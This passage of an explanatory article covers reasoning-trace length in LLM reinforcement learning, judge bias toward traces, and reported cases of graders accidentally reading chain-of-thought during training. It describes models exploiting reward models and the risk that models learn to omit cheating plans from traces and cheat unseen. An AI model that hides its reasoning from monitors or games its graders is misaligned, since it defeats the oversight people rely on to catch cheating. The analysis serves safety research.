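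### Whether longer reasoning deserves a reward

Rewarding long traces would make sense if longer reasoning led to better answers. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four models answer each question 20 times and compared the attempt that had the shortest trace with the one that had the longest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three math competitions.

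| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B (NVIDIA) | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B (DeepSeek) | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B (DeepSeek) | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The largest gap between the shortest and longest traces is 34.5 points. The researchers didn't set the length of the traces in this comparison, so the gap doesn't show that thinking less would make these models more accurate. A model that finds a good approach early can finish quickly, whereas one that takes a wrong turn may backtrack several times and still fail. In that case, the wrong turn causes both the length and the error, and stopping the model sooner wouldn't undo it. When Han and colleagues cut a small DeepSeek model's traces in half, it failed on about a quarter of the problems it had solved before.

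The pattern also holds only among attempts at the same question. Hassid and colleagues found that harder questions still need longer reasoning, so a developer who penalized every long trace would mostly be penalizing hard questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-670B did no better with its shortest traces (75.8%) than with randomly chosen ones (76.2%).

A second experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. The researchers trained models on short, long or randomly chosen traces for the same problems. Training on short traces made the models more accurate, and training on long ones made them slower without a significant gain. But short traces also contain less backtracking, so the benefit may come as much from cleaner reasoning as from brevity.

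GRPO ranks attempts at the same question against each other, as Hassid and colleagues did. If the shorter attempts are more often correct, a reward for correctness will favor them even without a penalty for length. But training can also make reasoning longer when no judge reads it, as happened with R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers, which a program checked, and one for putting its reasoning between tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because models learn to exploit them in large training runs.

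R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer as its accuracy on a math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often. Its training used no judge, so neither change can have earned reward by making the responses look careful. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in training, both accuracy and length jumped, which suggests that the extra reasoning was useful.

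Some of the growth in such runs may still be a side effect of the method. Hassid and colleagues cite a suggestion by Fatemi and colleagues that reinforcement learning itself encourages long responses. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues used shows one way this could happen. It averages over the tokens in each response, so a wrong response of 10,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets. Long failures are therefore discouraged less. (The formula that DeepSeek published for R1 doesn't include this averaging.)

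Reasoning traces can also get shorter during training, as they did in the early stages in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026). The researchers suspect that short traces led to better predictions at first because the base model had never trained with traces, but they say they have no complete explanation.

Factual questions show most clearly how the length of a model's reasoning can depend on how useful that reasoning is. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, tested a Qwen3 reasoning model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It got 18.9% right with an average of 1,255 tokens. When the researchers made its reasoning begin with the first few words of a direct answer, it got 20.7% right with an average of 891 tokens.

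They then trained the model with a judge that rewarded only answers that matched the reference, and started some attempts in this direct way. Accuracy rose to 28.3%, compared with 23.6% for ordinary GRPO. Responses first became much shorter. Later the average length rose again while the shortest responses stayed short, because the model answered easy questions at once and kept reasoning on hard ones. Under ordinary GRPO, responses grew longer in the model's old style with little improvement, then returned to about their original length.

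The questions in Natural Questions are also short and factual. Long reasoning seems to do little for accuracy on such questions, yet seeing a reasoning trace made the Qwen3-8B judge 36 points more likely to accept a wrong answer. A reward based on that judge's verdicts would therefore encourage a model to produce traces on questions where they help accuracy least.

Length can also earn reward when the judge doesn't prefer it. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that reward agents for finishing tasks on a computer. In runs of more than 16 steps, the false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37%, because the last five screenshots weren't enough to confirm that a long task was complete. An agent that failed after many steps might earn more than one that failed after a few, although long tasks may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

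A developer can check which kind of length a reward encourages before training starts. The developer has the model answer each question many times and checks the answers against a reference. If the judge accepts answers with longer traces more often, but those answers aren't correct more often, the judge is rewarding length. A stronger test would be to train the same model twice with the same judge, showing the judge the traces in only one run. If traces grew only in that run and accuracy was no better there, the model would be lengthening them in response to the judge.

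Another approach is to reward a trace for its effect on the final answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) tracks how the chance of a correct answer changes during a trace. Some passages raise it sharply and tangents lower it, and the researchers suggest using this measure as part of the reward. *CRoS* (2026) adds a bonus when the final answer depends on the reasoning, which it tests by scrambling the trace. Only correct answers can receive the bonus, however persuasive the trace. This method requires knowing which answers are correct, and on a factual question it might push a model to reason at length about something it could simply recall.

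### Developers' rules on grading the trace

DeepSeek did let some of R1's rewards depend on the trace. Its safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, read the reasoning as well as the answer. R1 also earned a reward for reasoning in a single language, because earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

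This made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. A reward that counts words leaves the model little room to persuade, but even a reward this simple can worsen performance when applied to the trace.

For reasons of safety more than accuracy, OpenAI and Anthropic treat it as an error when a grader reads the trace during training. Both companies read traces to catch misbehavior, such as a model planning to cheat on a test. If a grader rewards traces that show no misbehavior, a model may learn to leave its plan out of the trace and cheat anyway. Wang and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which supervising the reasoning directly brought modest gains but could encourage this kind of hidden cheating.

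Both companies have accidentally broken the rule. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes how graders had access to the traces in some of the training runs for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the traces less useful for monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

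According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical fault exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same fault also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller fault had exposed traces in a few of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding that earlier fault.

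Exposure on this scale would shift the incentive only slightly, even with a judge as easily swayed as Qwen3-8B. If that judge saw 8% of traces, a correct answer would still be worth about 33 points more than a wrong one, and a trace would add about 3 points to a wrong answer. Anthropic's graders are surely different, so these figures only show the rough scale. But training repeats the comparison many thousands of times, and a model can learn from a small reward if it is consistent. For monitoring, which thoughts a grader penalizes may also matter more than how often it reads the trace.
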